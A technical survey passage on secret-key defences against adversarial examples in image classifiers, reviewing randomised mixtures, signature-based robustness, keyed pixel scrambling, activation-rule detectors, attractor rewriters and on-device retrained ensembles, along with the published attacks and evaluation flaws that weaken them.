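The objection to secret keys is stronger for problems with only two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that for every two-class mixture, there is a fixed classifier that is at least as robust. This classifier takes a vote among the classifiers in the mixture and answers "plus" if the share of "plus" votes exceeds some threshold. The maker could publish this voting model and give it to everyone, and an attacker who knew all about it would do no better than one who attacked the mixture without knowing the key.

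Meunier and colleagues' example shows how this can happen. Their two classifiers never both answer "plus" at the same point, so a vote that requires more than half for "plus" always gives "minus". The vote gets 50% of the points wrong whatever the attacker does, compared with 75% for the mixture. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, but this one is more robust than the mixture by the measure that the mixture was supposed to improve.

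Pinot and colleagues' theorem that a mixture beats any single classifier does not contradict this, because their attacker is penalised for changing the image. In practice, a vote takes more computation, since the device has to run every classifier on every image. The theorem assumes that the maker is free to use such a vote. If he can only ship one network of a fixed size, separate keys may still help.

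With more than two classes, a secret key can give protection that no public model can. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five images from five classes, arranged in a ring. Neighbouring images are close enough that an attacker can change either one into the same altered image. A classifier has to give that altered image a single label, so it cannot protect both neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five images, and the attacker succeeds on at least three, or 60%.

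Two keyed copies can do better than the best public model. One gives every shared spot the label of its clockwise neighbour, and the other gives it the label of its anticlockwise neighbour. An attacker without the key has to guess whether to move each image clockwise or anticlockwise, so he succeeds 50% of the time, the lowest rate that any randomised classifier can achieve here. If the key leaks, he can fool either copy on all five images, compared with a 60% success rate against the best public model. The secrecy gap is therefore 50 points, but the improvement over the best public model is only 10.

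Gnecco Heredia and colleagues constructed other cases where the improvement over the best public model approaches 50 points. They also proved that an improvement requires particular patterns of overlap between classes, such as a ring of more than three images, or a group of images in which every pair has a spot within reach of both but no spot is within reach of them all. These patterns don't guarantee an improvement, and the researchers doubt that any quick test could pick out the data that would benefit. Their theorems cover data with finitely many possible inputs, so how much photographs would benefit remains open.

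### Security from hard problems

None of these results depends on the attacker's computing power. The secrecy gap is the protection that remains even if he can calculate the best perturbation for every possible key. Cryptographers usually require protection only against attackers with limited computing power. For many schemes, they give a proof, called a reduction, that anyone who could break the scheme without the key could also solve a mathematical problem they believe is infeasible. An attacker with unlimited time could still break the scheme by trying every key, but no real attacker has that much time.

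Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that robustness can rest on a computationally hard problem, at least for tasks built for the purpose. They start with any classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs but vulnerable to an attacker who changes a few parts of the input. They attach a digital signature to every input, which is a short string that only the holder of a private key can feasibly produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The new classifier labels the input as before if the signature is valid, and reports tampering if it is not.

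An attacker who changes only the signature gains nothing, because the original input still gets its original label. If he changes the input, he needs a new signature to match, and forging one is infeasible. Adversarial examples still exist, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could find a valid signature by trying every possible string.

In this simple version, whoever trains the classifier must be given the public key separately, and only someone with the private key can generate new examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a fresh pair of keys for each example and include the public key in the input. An attacker could then substitute his own public key and sign the altered input. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code, which adds so much redundancy that a small change cannot turn one key into another. The finished classifier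 contains no secret.

They also constructed a two-class task in which the classifier must always give a label and cannot report tampering instead. Feasible attacks on it almost never succeed, but an unlimited attacker can make it wrong about half the time. Conversely, they proved that if the inputs are easy to generate and a classifier resists feasible attackers better than unlimited ones, then there must be problems whose solutions are easy to check but infeasible to find. Any defence of this kind therefore depends on an unproven assumption about hard problems, as most cryptography does.

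The construction does not work for the camera in the bank vault, because the scene in front of it has no signature. The camera could sign each picture as it takes it, which would reveal later tampering with the file. But a burglar who wears a specially printed pattern changes the scene before the camera signs the picture, so the signature is still valid. Signatures are also too strict for ordinary images, since compressing a photograph invalidates its signature even if the content looks the same.

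The signature scheme comes with a reduction, which shows that anyone who finds an adversarial example for the new classifier has forged a signature. A comparable proof for an ordinary keyed classifier would have to show that anyone who can fool a copy without its key can also solve a hard problem. Weak spots that the copies share are an obstacle to such a proof. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can make practical tasks such as image classification any more robust.

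## Scrambling the input with a secret key

Nobody has proved an ordinary keyed image classifier secure, but researchers have built and tested several. The simplest kind puts a scrambler in front of the network. The key determines how the scrambler rearranges or alters the pixels, and the maker trains the network on images scrambled with that key. An attacker without the key cannot work out exactly what the network receives, and so cannot compute the network's gradient with respect to the original pixels.

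The networks in these tests date from 2018 to 2024, and their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models. The tests are still useful because they show that the same defence could look nearly perfect or useless depending on the attack.

### One secret order for all the pixels

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first defence built on a cryptographic key. Their key is a random order of the pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 10, 200, 30 and 90, and the key is (3, 1, 4, 2). The scrambler outputs the third pixel first, then the first, the fourth and the second, which gives 30, 10, 90, 200. It applies the same order to every training image and to every image that the finished device receives. If P(x, k) is the image x scrambled with key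 k, and E gives the network's score for each class j, the device returns

argmaxⱼ E(P(x, k))ⱼ.

Taran and colleagues wanted every self-driving car to have its own key and its own classifier, and accepted that this makes training harder than for one shared model. They also required that the scrambling not depend on the training data, so that nobody could learn the scrambling from that data.

Taran and colleagues call their attacker grey-box. He knows the design, has the training and test images, and sees the label the device gives to any image he submits, but he doesn't know the key or see what happens inside. They admit that an attacker who saw the scrambler's output could easily discover the key. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, two queries would be enough. He could set each pixel's brightness to its row number in one image and to its column number in the other, and the scrambled versions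 would show where every pixel had gone. With labels alone, he would need at least 1,931 queries. They therefore assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip.

They tested the defence on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and of Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a model mislabel an image. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with three different measures of the change's size. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier mislabelled.

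| Images and attack | Ordinary, untouched | Ordinary, attacked | Keyed, untouched | Keyed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 1.0 | 92.1 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 | about 100 | 3.0 | 8.6 to 14.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast gradient sign | 8.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 27.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5 | about 100 | 11.5 | 12.1 to 13.5 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack almost always fooled the ordinary classifier, but it caused fewer errors in the keyed one than the much simpler one-step attack did. Like DeepFool, it stops just past the decision boundary of the model it attacks, which often isn't far enough to cross another model's boundary. Taran and colleagues also appear to have built all their adversarial examples on the ordinary classifier, and they report none built on a keyed classifier with a different key. The low error rates may therefore be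 due as much to the choice of attack as to the key.

### Several scramblers at once

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020) describes the same group's later version, key-based diversified aggregation. It runs several networks side by side, each behind its own keyed scrambler, and adds up their scores. Each scrambler breaks the image into wave patterns, flips the signs of some of the finer ones according to the key, and converts the result back to pixels. It leaves the coarsest patterns alone and doesn't move pixels around. The image looks almost unchanged to a person, so the networks lose little accuracy. Adding more networks improves the combined answer.

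On CIFAR-10, the researchers built three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack using an ordinary network. Two caused no more errors than an ordinary network makes on untouched images, and the third succeeded on about 2% of images. The researchers also trained a complete system with different keys and used it to craft attacks that change one, three or five pixels. These raised the original keyed system's error by at most half a percentage point. When they ran the few-pixel attack directly on each target, using only its outputs, unprotected networks mislabelled roughly 35% to 80% of images, while the keyed system did about as well as on untouched images.

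However, the key may account for little of the protection. The researchers also retrained the ordinary network from a different random start, without a key, and most of the attacks built on the first network failed against the second. They took this as evidence that such attacks transfer less well than others had claimed. It also means that a copy without a key would have looked fairly safe in this test from attacks built on another such copy.

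A filter that uses no secret key might also explain the few-pixel results. Before scrambling the image, the system replaces any pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours with a local average, which could undo much of an attack that changes at most five pixels. The published comparison doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of the keys.

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* also claims that an attacker cannot find one perturbation that fools all the networks at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later attack on mixtures gives reason to doubt this.

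### Scrambling within small blocks

Shuffling the whole image destroys the local patterns that image networks rely on. When other researchers tried Taran and colleagues' shuffle on CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy on images no attacker had altered was only 65.16%, compared with 95.45% without scrambling. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, its accuracy was 9.99%.

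In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) divided the image into square blocks and shuffled the colour values within each block, using the same secret order for every block. The blocks stay in place, which preserves the overall layout. A block of M by M pixels contains n = 3M² colour values, so there are n! possible keys, or about 479 million for M = 2 and 1.2 × 10⁶¹ for M = 4. Larger blocks allow more keys but reduce accuracy. A small network correctly labelled 94.1% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images with M = 2, 91.6% with M = 4 and 73.5% with M = 16.

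In a longer paper, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, added two more scramblers. Bit flipping picks a secret half of the positions in each block and replaces every value v there with 255 − v. The other method, which they call FFX encryption, replaces the values at a secret half of the positions with encrypted ones from a lookup table. Each has

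n! / ((n/2)!)²

possible keys, or about 3.2 × 10¹³ for M = 4. With blocks of that size, the three methods reached between 91.8% and 93.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they reached more than 72%, compared with 73.7% for the unprotected network.

In the paper, the attacker knows the network's weights and the scrambling algorithm but not the key. The table shows each attack's success rate (%) on CIFAR-10, with M = 4 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

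| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack through the network with a wrong key | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| The same after improving the guessed key | 3.7 | 77.8 | 3.3 |
| Scramble with the improved key, attack, unscramble | 3.9 | 78.2 | not reported |
| Average the gradient over 30 keys | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Attack a substitute trained with the attacker's own key | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

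The last three rows are the main adaptive tests. To improve his guess, the attacker starts with a random key, runs the stolen network on 128 images, swaps two entries of the key and keeps the swap if accuracy rises. Ten passes through all pairs of entries take at most 11,280 trial swaps. This was enough to defeat bit flipping, which has 32 trillion keys. The attacker doesn't have to find the whole key at once, because he can use small rises in accuracy to see that he is getting closer, much like an attacker who guesses an instruction key one byte at a time. The paper's text describes the success rate of the scramble-and-unscramble attack as very low for bit flipping, but its table gives 78.22%.

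Bit flipping also shows that having many possible keys can provide little protection. With M = 16, the number of possible keys has 230 digits, but a gradient attack using a randomly chosen wrong key succeeded 99% of the time.

Pixel shuffling and FFX encryption withstood all these attacks. But several of the attacks had little chance of succeeding, because a network hardly works when its input is scrambled with the wrong key. In *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) ran similar networks with 100 wrong keys and measured average accuracies between 12.5% and 20.2%, when random guessing would give 10%. The gradient of such a network mostly shows how to fool a classifier that already gets most images wrong. Averaging gradients over 30 wrong keys, apparently all with the same stolen network, may therefore just average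 30 poor directions. Against pixel shuffling and bit flipping, this attack did worse than using a single wrong key.

The substitute is the more serious test because it gives the attacker a working model. It is also the closest to the example of the burglar with a home camera. But AprilPyone and Kiya report one success rate for each scrambler and don't describe an attack designed to transfer between keys.

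### The answers the attacker may not see

AprilPyone and Kiya call their setting white-box apart from the key, but the attacker is also not allowed to see the network's output under the correct key. Even the attacks that the paper calls black-box query the network through the attacker's own wrong key.

This restriction rules out every ordinary query attack on the victim's device. It also stops the attacker from testing an adversarial example on the device or checking his guesses against its answers. Taran and colleagues' attacker can do all of this, because he sees the label for any image he submits. The restriction also fits poorly with self-driving cars, which AprilPyone and Kiya suggest as an application. A car's owner doesn't need the key to feed images to its camera and watch how it reacts.

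*Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledged that black-box attacks on the block-wise defence need no key, and proposed a vote among several keyed networks. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) measured the problem on a vision transformer trained on images with pixels shuffled in blocks of 16 by 16. Three gradient attacks without the key left the model with 94% to 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Square attack, which alters square patches of the image and uses the model's outputs to decide which changes to keep, reduced its accuracy to 0.43%.

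Combining four networks with different keys barely helped, raising the figure to 1.54%. Accuracy was much higher when the device averaged the outputs of three or all four networks, chosen at random for each query. It kept 76.5% accuracy under the Square attack and 76.29% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes Square. The attacker could no longer tell whether an output had changed because of his patch or because of the random choice. But there are only five possible combinations of networks, so an attacker could average out much of the variation by repeating each query several times. Iijima and colleagues don't report testing this.

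They also rank their model above the best on the RobustBench leaderboard, but the leaderboard models are tested against an attacker who knows everything about them, while theirs is tested against one who lacks the keys. Block shuffling and a secret key, the main ingredients of its predecessor, had left a single network almost defenceless against query attacks, so the comparison is better evidence for the random choice than for scrambling.

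### Training a way around the scrambler

The most damaging test of block shuffling came from outside the group that designed it. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, kept the threat model that AprilPyone and Kiya had set. Their attacker has the network's weights and training images but neither the key nor any outputs under it. He doesn't try to find the key:

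1. He freezes the stolen network f and puts a new, trainable network h where the scrambler used to be.
2. He feeds ordinary labelled images through h and then f, and adjusts only h until f labels them correctly.
3. He runs a gradient attack on the combined model and uses the resulting adversarial examples against the real device.

In the second step, he looks for the parameters ψ that minimise the average classification error L:

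min_ψ E[L(f(h_ψ(x)), y)].

The new network only has to produce an output that f can classify, so it doesn't need to reproduce the secret order. Gradients pass through the new network easily.

The protected classifier labelled 96.98% of untouched CIFAR-10 images correctly, but this attack reduced its accuracy to 0% with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy also fell to 0% under a limit on the total size of the change, where attacks transferred from other models had left it at about 69%. An attacker with the key could not have reduced accuracy any further, so the secrecy gap was zero.

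In 2018, Taran and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might train a "bypass" around the scrambler, but they thought this would require seeing the scrambler's output. Rusu and colleagues later showed that an attacker can use the classifier's weights and some labelled images instead. This doesn't directly contradict Taran and colleagues, who don't list the weights among the things their attacker has, but it means their defence depends on hiding the weights as well as the key.

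When copies have separate keys, the attack is further limited because it requires the victim's weights. A thief who copies the files from the vault camera could use it even if the key stays locked in a chip, but a burglar who owns only a home camera could not, because each camera's network is trained for its own key. His best option is still to build an attack against a copy he controls and hope that it transfers to the vault camera.

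### One key for each device

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) tested that case in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*. (MaungMaung is the AprilPyone of the earlier papers.) They wanted to give each phone or car its own key without training a network from scratch each time, so they started with one public vision transformer and adjusted it separately for each key, using images shuffled with that key. Their attacker knows the method and has the public model and the training data. He makes a substitute model with his own key and attacks that.

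Copies made by adjusting all 86.6 million parameters correctly labelled 82.0% to 83.4% of untouched ImageNet images. Adversarial examples built on the substitute model, with a budget of 4/255, reduced this accuracy only to between 79.6% and 81.5%. Examples built on the public model reduced it slightly more, to just under 79%.

MaungMaung and colleagues also tried LoRA, a method that needs less computation and adjusts only about 1.4 million parameters. These copies were almost as accurate on untouched images and just as resistant to attacks built on the public model. Against attacks built on a substitute model with a different key, however, their accuracy dropped to 51.56% with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, 7.62% with 8 by 8 and 0.73% with 16 by 16. The protection almost vanished with larger blocks, even though the number of possible keys grows enormously with block size. The researchers suspect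 that LoRA didn't fully adapt the network's first layer to the shuffling, but they left the cause for later work.

A maker would have a strong incentive to use LoRA, even though full adjustment is safer. Full adjustment took about 15 hours on four data-centre processors, or 60 processor-hours for each key, while LoRA took about 20. Giving each of a million cars its own key would take about 60 million processor-hours with full adjustment.

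Even the good results for full adjustment don't show that the key made the copies differ. The vision transformer first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies the values in each patch by a table of weights. Rearranging those weights to match the shuffled pixels cancels the shuffle, as in the toy classifier, so a keyed copy can compute exactly the same function as the public model. The copies in the experiment evidently didn't, but the differences may have come from training rather than from the key. A fair comparison would include copies trained without a key from different random starts, and the paper has none.

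The choice of attack may also have made the defence look stronger than it is. MaungMaung and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is designed to fool the model it runs on, and its adversarial inputs can transfer poorly to other models. Rusu and colleagues tested another keyed classifier against different attacks generated on the same source model. Its accuracy was 70.29% under AutoAttack and 44.06% under an ordinary gradient attack with many small steps.

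### The defenders' case against white-box tests

The designers of these defences object to evaluations that assume the attacker knows everything. Taran and colleagues argue that no algorithm is secure without a secret the attacker lacks, so defences meant to survive full disclosure will rarely be of practical use. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* adds that researchers misapply Kerckhoffs's principle when they use it to justify white-box tests of models without keys. The principle assumes a secret key, and without one the defender has no advantage over the attacker. Also, most real systems don't publish their trained weights.

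Much of this argument is right. Nobody considers a cipher broken because someone with the key can read the messages, and a burglar with a home camera doesn't know the key in the vault's camera. MaungMaung and colleagues also concede that it is unfair to rank their models against hardened models that have no secret key.

But the burglar does own the home camera and may learn everything about that copy, including its key, so an attack on another copy could realistically start from full knowledge of this one. The comparison with ciphers also leaves out that ciphers earned their reputation by surviving years of outsiders' attempts to break them. Kiya and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that keyed scrambling as a defence was still in its infancy.

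Measuring the secrecy gap requires a test with the true key, even if no real attacker would have it. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) scrambles features of medical images so that a server cannot recognise patients. In its main threat model the server lacks the key, but the paper also tests what protection remains when the server has it. The paper is about privacy rather than adversarial examples, but scramblers for image classifiers would benefit from the same two tests.

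An attack with the wrong key is most informative when it succeeds, as it did against the LoRA copies, because a failure rules out only that attack with those guessed keys. Rusu and colleagues illustrated this with a keyed defence of their own. For each image, their device trains a tiny network to reproduce the colours from the pixel positions, then passes that network's internal values to the classifier. A 64-bit key determines the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the pixels. With the right key, the classifier labelled 93% of untouched CIFAR-10 images correctly. With 100,000 wrong keys, its accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best wrong key reached 57%.

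They then trained ten complete substitutes, using the ten most promising of those wrong keys. With a budget of 8/255, the combined attacks from all ten left the victim at 75.64% accuracy. Attacks built on a single public-style model with no key, trained on adversarial examples, reduced accuracy to 39.20%, and the trained bypass reduced it to 35.32%. If they had stopped after the wrong-key copies, they would have thought the classifier more than twice as robust as it was.

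## Copies whose internal workings differ

A maker can change the network itself from copy to copy instead of scrambling the image. Of three such designs published between 2019 and 2023, one trains each network under a secret rule, another adds a small secret component to a finished network, and the third lets every device train its own networks after the sale. Their designers tested them on small images with networks that are now long out of date, so the reported percentages are only of historical interest. But some of the weaknesses follow from the designs themselves, and a larger network would not remove them.

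### A secret rule for activations

Shumailov and colleagues designed Sitatapatra for firms like their camera maker. The key is a polynomial f and a limit t, which together rule out certain activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. If f(x) = 2x² + 3x + 5 and t = 6, an activation of 0.2 is allowed because it gives 5.68, but an activation of 0.5 is forbidden because it gives 7. During training, the maker adds a penalty of f(x) for every activation x with f(x) > t, so the network learns to classify ordinary images without producing forbidden activations. The finished device checks the activations for every image and raises an alarm if any are forbidden. Adversarial examples often drive some activations unusually high, so they should set off the alarm.

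The key also controls a component called the guard. A layer in this kind of network produces a stack of maps, or channels, each showing where in the image one feature appears. The guard strengthens some channels and weakens others:

h(x) = x · (γ · pool(x)φ).

Here pool(x) is the average of each channel, φ is a table of trained numbers, and γ is a list of secret constants between 0 and 1 that the maker draws using the key as a random seed. Shumailov and colleagues hoped that different constants would push training towards different networks, but this is not guaranteed, because training can cancel the constants. If γ halves the weight of a channel, doubling the matching entries of φ restores it. Two copies with different keys could therefore compute the same function, just as a vision transformer can undo a pixel shuffle.

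To test the design, the researchers built attacks on one ResNet-18 network and tried them on another with a different key. They set the alarm to go off for fewer than 1% of ordinary images. They also tried most of the attacks on two ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting points. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the second network labelled correctly, and how often the keyed network raised the alarm.

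| Attack | Ordinary network | Keyed network | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of 0.02 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 1.2 |
| One gradient step of 0.05 | 22.7 (step of 0.06) | 44.7 | 0.8 |
| One gradient step of 0.15 | not reported | 24.0 | 93.0 |
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | not reported | 60.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 88.2 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 15.0 | 20.6 | 95.5 |
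| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 10.4 | 15.7 | 98.6 |

The Sitatapatra paper reports that the defence detects more than 95% of all adversarial examples on ResNet-18, but in its own results this holds only for the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which changed some pixel values by a quarter of the brightness range or more. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a budget, changed values by only about 0.05. The keyed network mislabelled 39% of the resulting images, compared with 6% of untouched ones, and almost never raised the alarm. When the attack took a single step of 0.05, the network mislabelled 55% of images and raised the alarm on less than 1%. An attacker with only one attempt would choose an attack like these, and wouldn't need to know the network's secret detection rule, because small changes rarely violate it.

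The keys also did little to make the copies differ. Under an attack with a single step of 0.02, the ordinary network that the attack was built on kept 18.1% accuracy and the other ordinary network kept 50.2%, a difference of 32 points. The keyed pair kept 39.3% and 59.4%, a difference of only 20 points. The keyed networks were harder to fool even when the attacker knew everything about them. For this attack, the extra protection seems to come from how the maker trains the networks, not from the difference between their keys.

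Shumailov and colleagues had claimed less for the Taboo Trap, their earlier version of the alarm. They wrote that attacks with many steps could break it, and that they wanted to stop large-scale attacks that take little computation. They also found that some keys protect better than others. Three rules, applied to networks that read handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy, caught 94%, 92% and 61% of attacks by projected gradient descent. A maker who drew keys without testing them could therefore give some customers much weaker protection than others. Researchers still develop detectors based on a network's internal activity. One such detector, *NeuroTrace* (2026), has not yet been tested against attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

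If two copies' keys are too similar, an attack built on one can also work on the other. On the digit network, Shumailov and colleagues compared the rules 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 and 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6. The first permits positive activations up to about 0.28 and the second up to about 0.22. Carlini–Wagner attacks built on the copy with the stricter rule worked almost as well on the other copy, but attacks in the opposite direction did not. The maker therefore has to test each pair of keys in both directions and discard keys that are too similar. Very strict rules detect more attacks but make the network hard to train, which further limits the choice of keys.

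Running a keyed network takes only 0.6% to 7.5% more computation than running an ordinary one. The main added work is training a network for every key, so cheap home cameras would have to share keys.

### Adding a secret component to a finished network

Zhang and colleagues wanted to make copies without any training. Their seller trains one original model M and adds to its scores the output of a small component R, called a rewriter, which depends on the buyer's key kᵢ:

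Mᵢ(x) = (M(x) + R(x, kᵢ)) / ‖M(x) + R(x, kᵢ)‖₁.

The division only rescales the scores and does not affect which class comes first.

Their best rewriter borrows a technique from digital watermarking. For each class, it holds several secret patterns with one number per pixel. It multiplies the image by each pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products to get a number yₕ. It then measures how far these numbers lie from the points of an evenly spaced grid:

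e′ⱼ = Σₕ αₕ |yₕ + δ/2 − δ · round(yₕ/δ + ½)|.

Here j is the class, δ is the grid spacing and the αₕ are fixed weights. The rewriter gives the class a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the distance is smaller. With a spacing of 1, the grid points are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. As y moves from 3.5 to 4, the distance rises from zero to its maximum of one half, then falls back to zero as y reaches 4.5.

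The rewriter's score therefore rises and falls steeply with small changes to the image, while the original model's score changes slowly. An attack that follows the slope of the combined score moves towards a nearby bump or hole, which the researchers call an attractor. Another copy has different patterns, so its attractors are elsewhere. Ordinary images mostly keep their labels, because the original model usually scores one class so far above the others that the rewriter cannot change which class scores highest.

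The other main rewriter needs no patterns. It gives every class a secret partner and adds a share α of the partner's score:

Mᵢ(x) ∝ M(x) + α · πᵢ(M(x)),

where πᵢ rearranges the scores according to the key. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.8. If "ship" is the partner of "cat" in one copy, an attacker who wants to lower the score for "cat" has to lower the original model's scores for both. In another copy, "cat" may have a different partner. Ten classes allow 10!, or about 3.6 million, arrangements.

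Both rewriters lowered accuracy. The original model labelled 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.5% for copies with attractors and 94.0% for copies with partner classes. On a set of German traffic signs, the figures were 95.8%, 95.3% and 95.1%.

Zhang and colleagues then attacked one copy and tried the successful examples on another. They used three attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves along the border between labels towards the original image. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the border from many random probes, and GeoDA treats the border as nearly flat. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that also fooled the second copy.

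| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | Signs: boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Partner classes | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Separate training and attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

In the paper's headline result, 0.5% of HopSkipJump attacks on traffic signs transferred between copies with attractors. The figure for separately trained copies is 6.5% in the abstract but 7.0% in the full results. Partner classes alone did worse than separate training in five of the six tests. With a simpler version of the attractors, in which the rewriter's score rises steadily instead of going up and down, between 13.5% and 47.7% of attacks transferred.

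The low figures for separate training suggest that these attacks transfer poorly in any case. Like DeepFool, all three stop just across the decision boundary of the attacker's own copy. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack designed to transfer.

### Buyers who pool their copies

An attacker with several copies can look for what they have in common. For their collusion attack, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the buyers knew everything about their own copies. The buyers average the copies' scores, which weakens the attractors because each copy has them in different places. They then run DeepFool on the average and keep only the examples that fool every copy they own. Against copies with both separate training and attractors, the attack's success rate on a new victim rose gradually and roughly linearly with the number of copies the buyers had.

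Three members of the same team found the same pattern in *Adaptive Attractors* and concluded that the attack would always succeed if the attackers had enough copies. They proposed varying the weight of the attractors with the original model's lead, which is the difference between its two highest scores. The weight is large when the lead is very small or very large, and close to zero in between. With this change, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 colluding copies.

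The result was less clear for a collusion version of the boundary attack, which needs only predicted labels and requires the image to fool every colluding copy at each step. The researchers could make it work with at most ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on traffic signs. Its success rate grew more slowly than with the old attractors, but they could not tell whether it would level off.

The new weighting also made it harder for an attacker to fool their own copy. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's success rate against that copy fell from 97.5% to 44.3%, and GeoDA's fell from 94.8% to 25.6%. The share of HopSkipJump's successful attacks that transferred to other copies stayed at 2.5%. Either the new copies had fewer weaknesses, or the attacks were less able to find them.

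### Whether the original weak spots survive

The formulas show that the original model's worst weak spots are still there. In the new scheme, the attractors have the weight

α = (1 − ε) · (highest score − second-highest score) / (max A − min A)

when the original model is very confident, where A is the list of attractor scores and ε is a small number. The attractors can then reduce the leading class's lead by at most a fraction 1 − ε, so that class always stays in front. The researchers chose this weight so that copies would keep the right labels on ordinary images. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the original model is right. If an attacker alters an image so that the original model is very confident in a wrong answer, every copy gives the same wrong answer.

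A similar limit applies to partner classes. Suppose that the original model's scores add up to 1 and that it gives a wrong class the score p. With α = 0.8, any other class can reach at most 0.8p + (1 − p). The wrong class therefore wins in every copy if

p > 0.8p + (1 − p),

that is, if p is more than five sixths. A single altered image that makes the original model 84% confident in a wrong answer fools all 3.6 million copies.

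The first version of the attractors lacks this exact guarantee, but it leaves most ordinary labels unchanged for the same reason. Added scores that rarely change a confident right answer should also rarely change a confident wrong one.

Attractors thus mainly misdirect the search. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the slope that an attack follows but leaves the weak spot in place. *Adaptive Attractors* describes the copies similarly. In one of its two mathematical models, each copy has all the weak regions of the original, plus new ones from its own attractors, so an attack that lands in an original region works on every copy. This model predicted the results of the collusion attack better than the other, in which the original and the rewriter jointly determine how well each attack works. Most of the successful attacks the researchers examined had worked mainly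 by changing the attractor scores. A smaller group had worked mainly by changing the original model's scores, usually on images that started near a border.

An attacker who can open his own device can easily find the shared weak spots. The attractor component is a 2-kilobyte addition to an unchanged network, so he can remove it and run a gradient attack on the original model, which all the other copies contain. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that protected hardware hides the network.

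An attacker who sees only labels could still show his copy many ordinary images and train a substitute on the answers. Ordinary images rarely reveal the attractors, so the substitute would probably learn the original model's behaviour without them. He could then attack the substitute with any method that transfers well. Neither paper tested this. Training a separate original for each buyer would remove the shared network, but it would require the repeated training that the rewriters were meant to avoid.

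### Devices that train their own networks

In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019), the customer's device makes the copies. A car, for example, leaves the factory with a standard network and the training images. When its computer is idle, it adds random noise to the network's weights and trains the result until accuracy stops improving. It repeats this to make, say, 20 networks, and can replace them later. The random numbers never leave the car, so they serve as its key.

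The car runs each road sign through its own networks and uses the majority answer. If the networks disagree, it can also raise an alarm and ask the driver. The idea came from an experiment with newly trained networks. Carlini–Wagner examples built on the factory network fooled a new one 7% of the time on digits and traffic signs and 17% on CIFAR-10. When several new networks made mistakes, they often gave different wrong answers, so a vote could correct the error and reveal the attack.

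Disagreement revealed about half of the attacks with three networks and more than 90% with 20. At the best noise settings, the majority gave the right label for 98% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but it did less well on digits. Networks trained from scratch gave nearly perfect protection on all three sets of images, which suggests that networks derived from the factory model keep some of its weak spots.

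Making 20 networks for road signs took about 45 minutes on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots. Each new network started from the factory network and needed 11 to 18 passes through the training images, compared with 22 to 44 from scratch. Running all 20 networks on every image is slow, so Song and colleagues let the car stop running them once enough agree. The car then needed three to eight networks on average, depending on the alarm setting. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, stopping early reduced the share of attacks that the car withstood by 2.2 percentage points.

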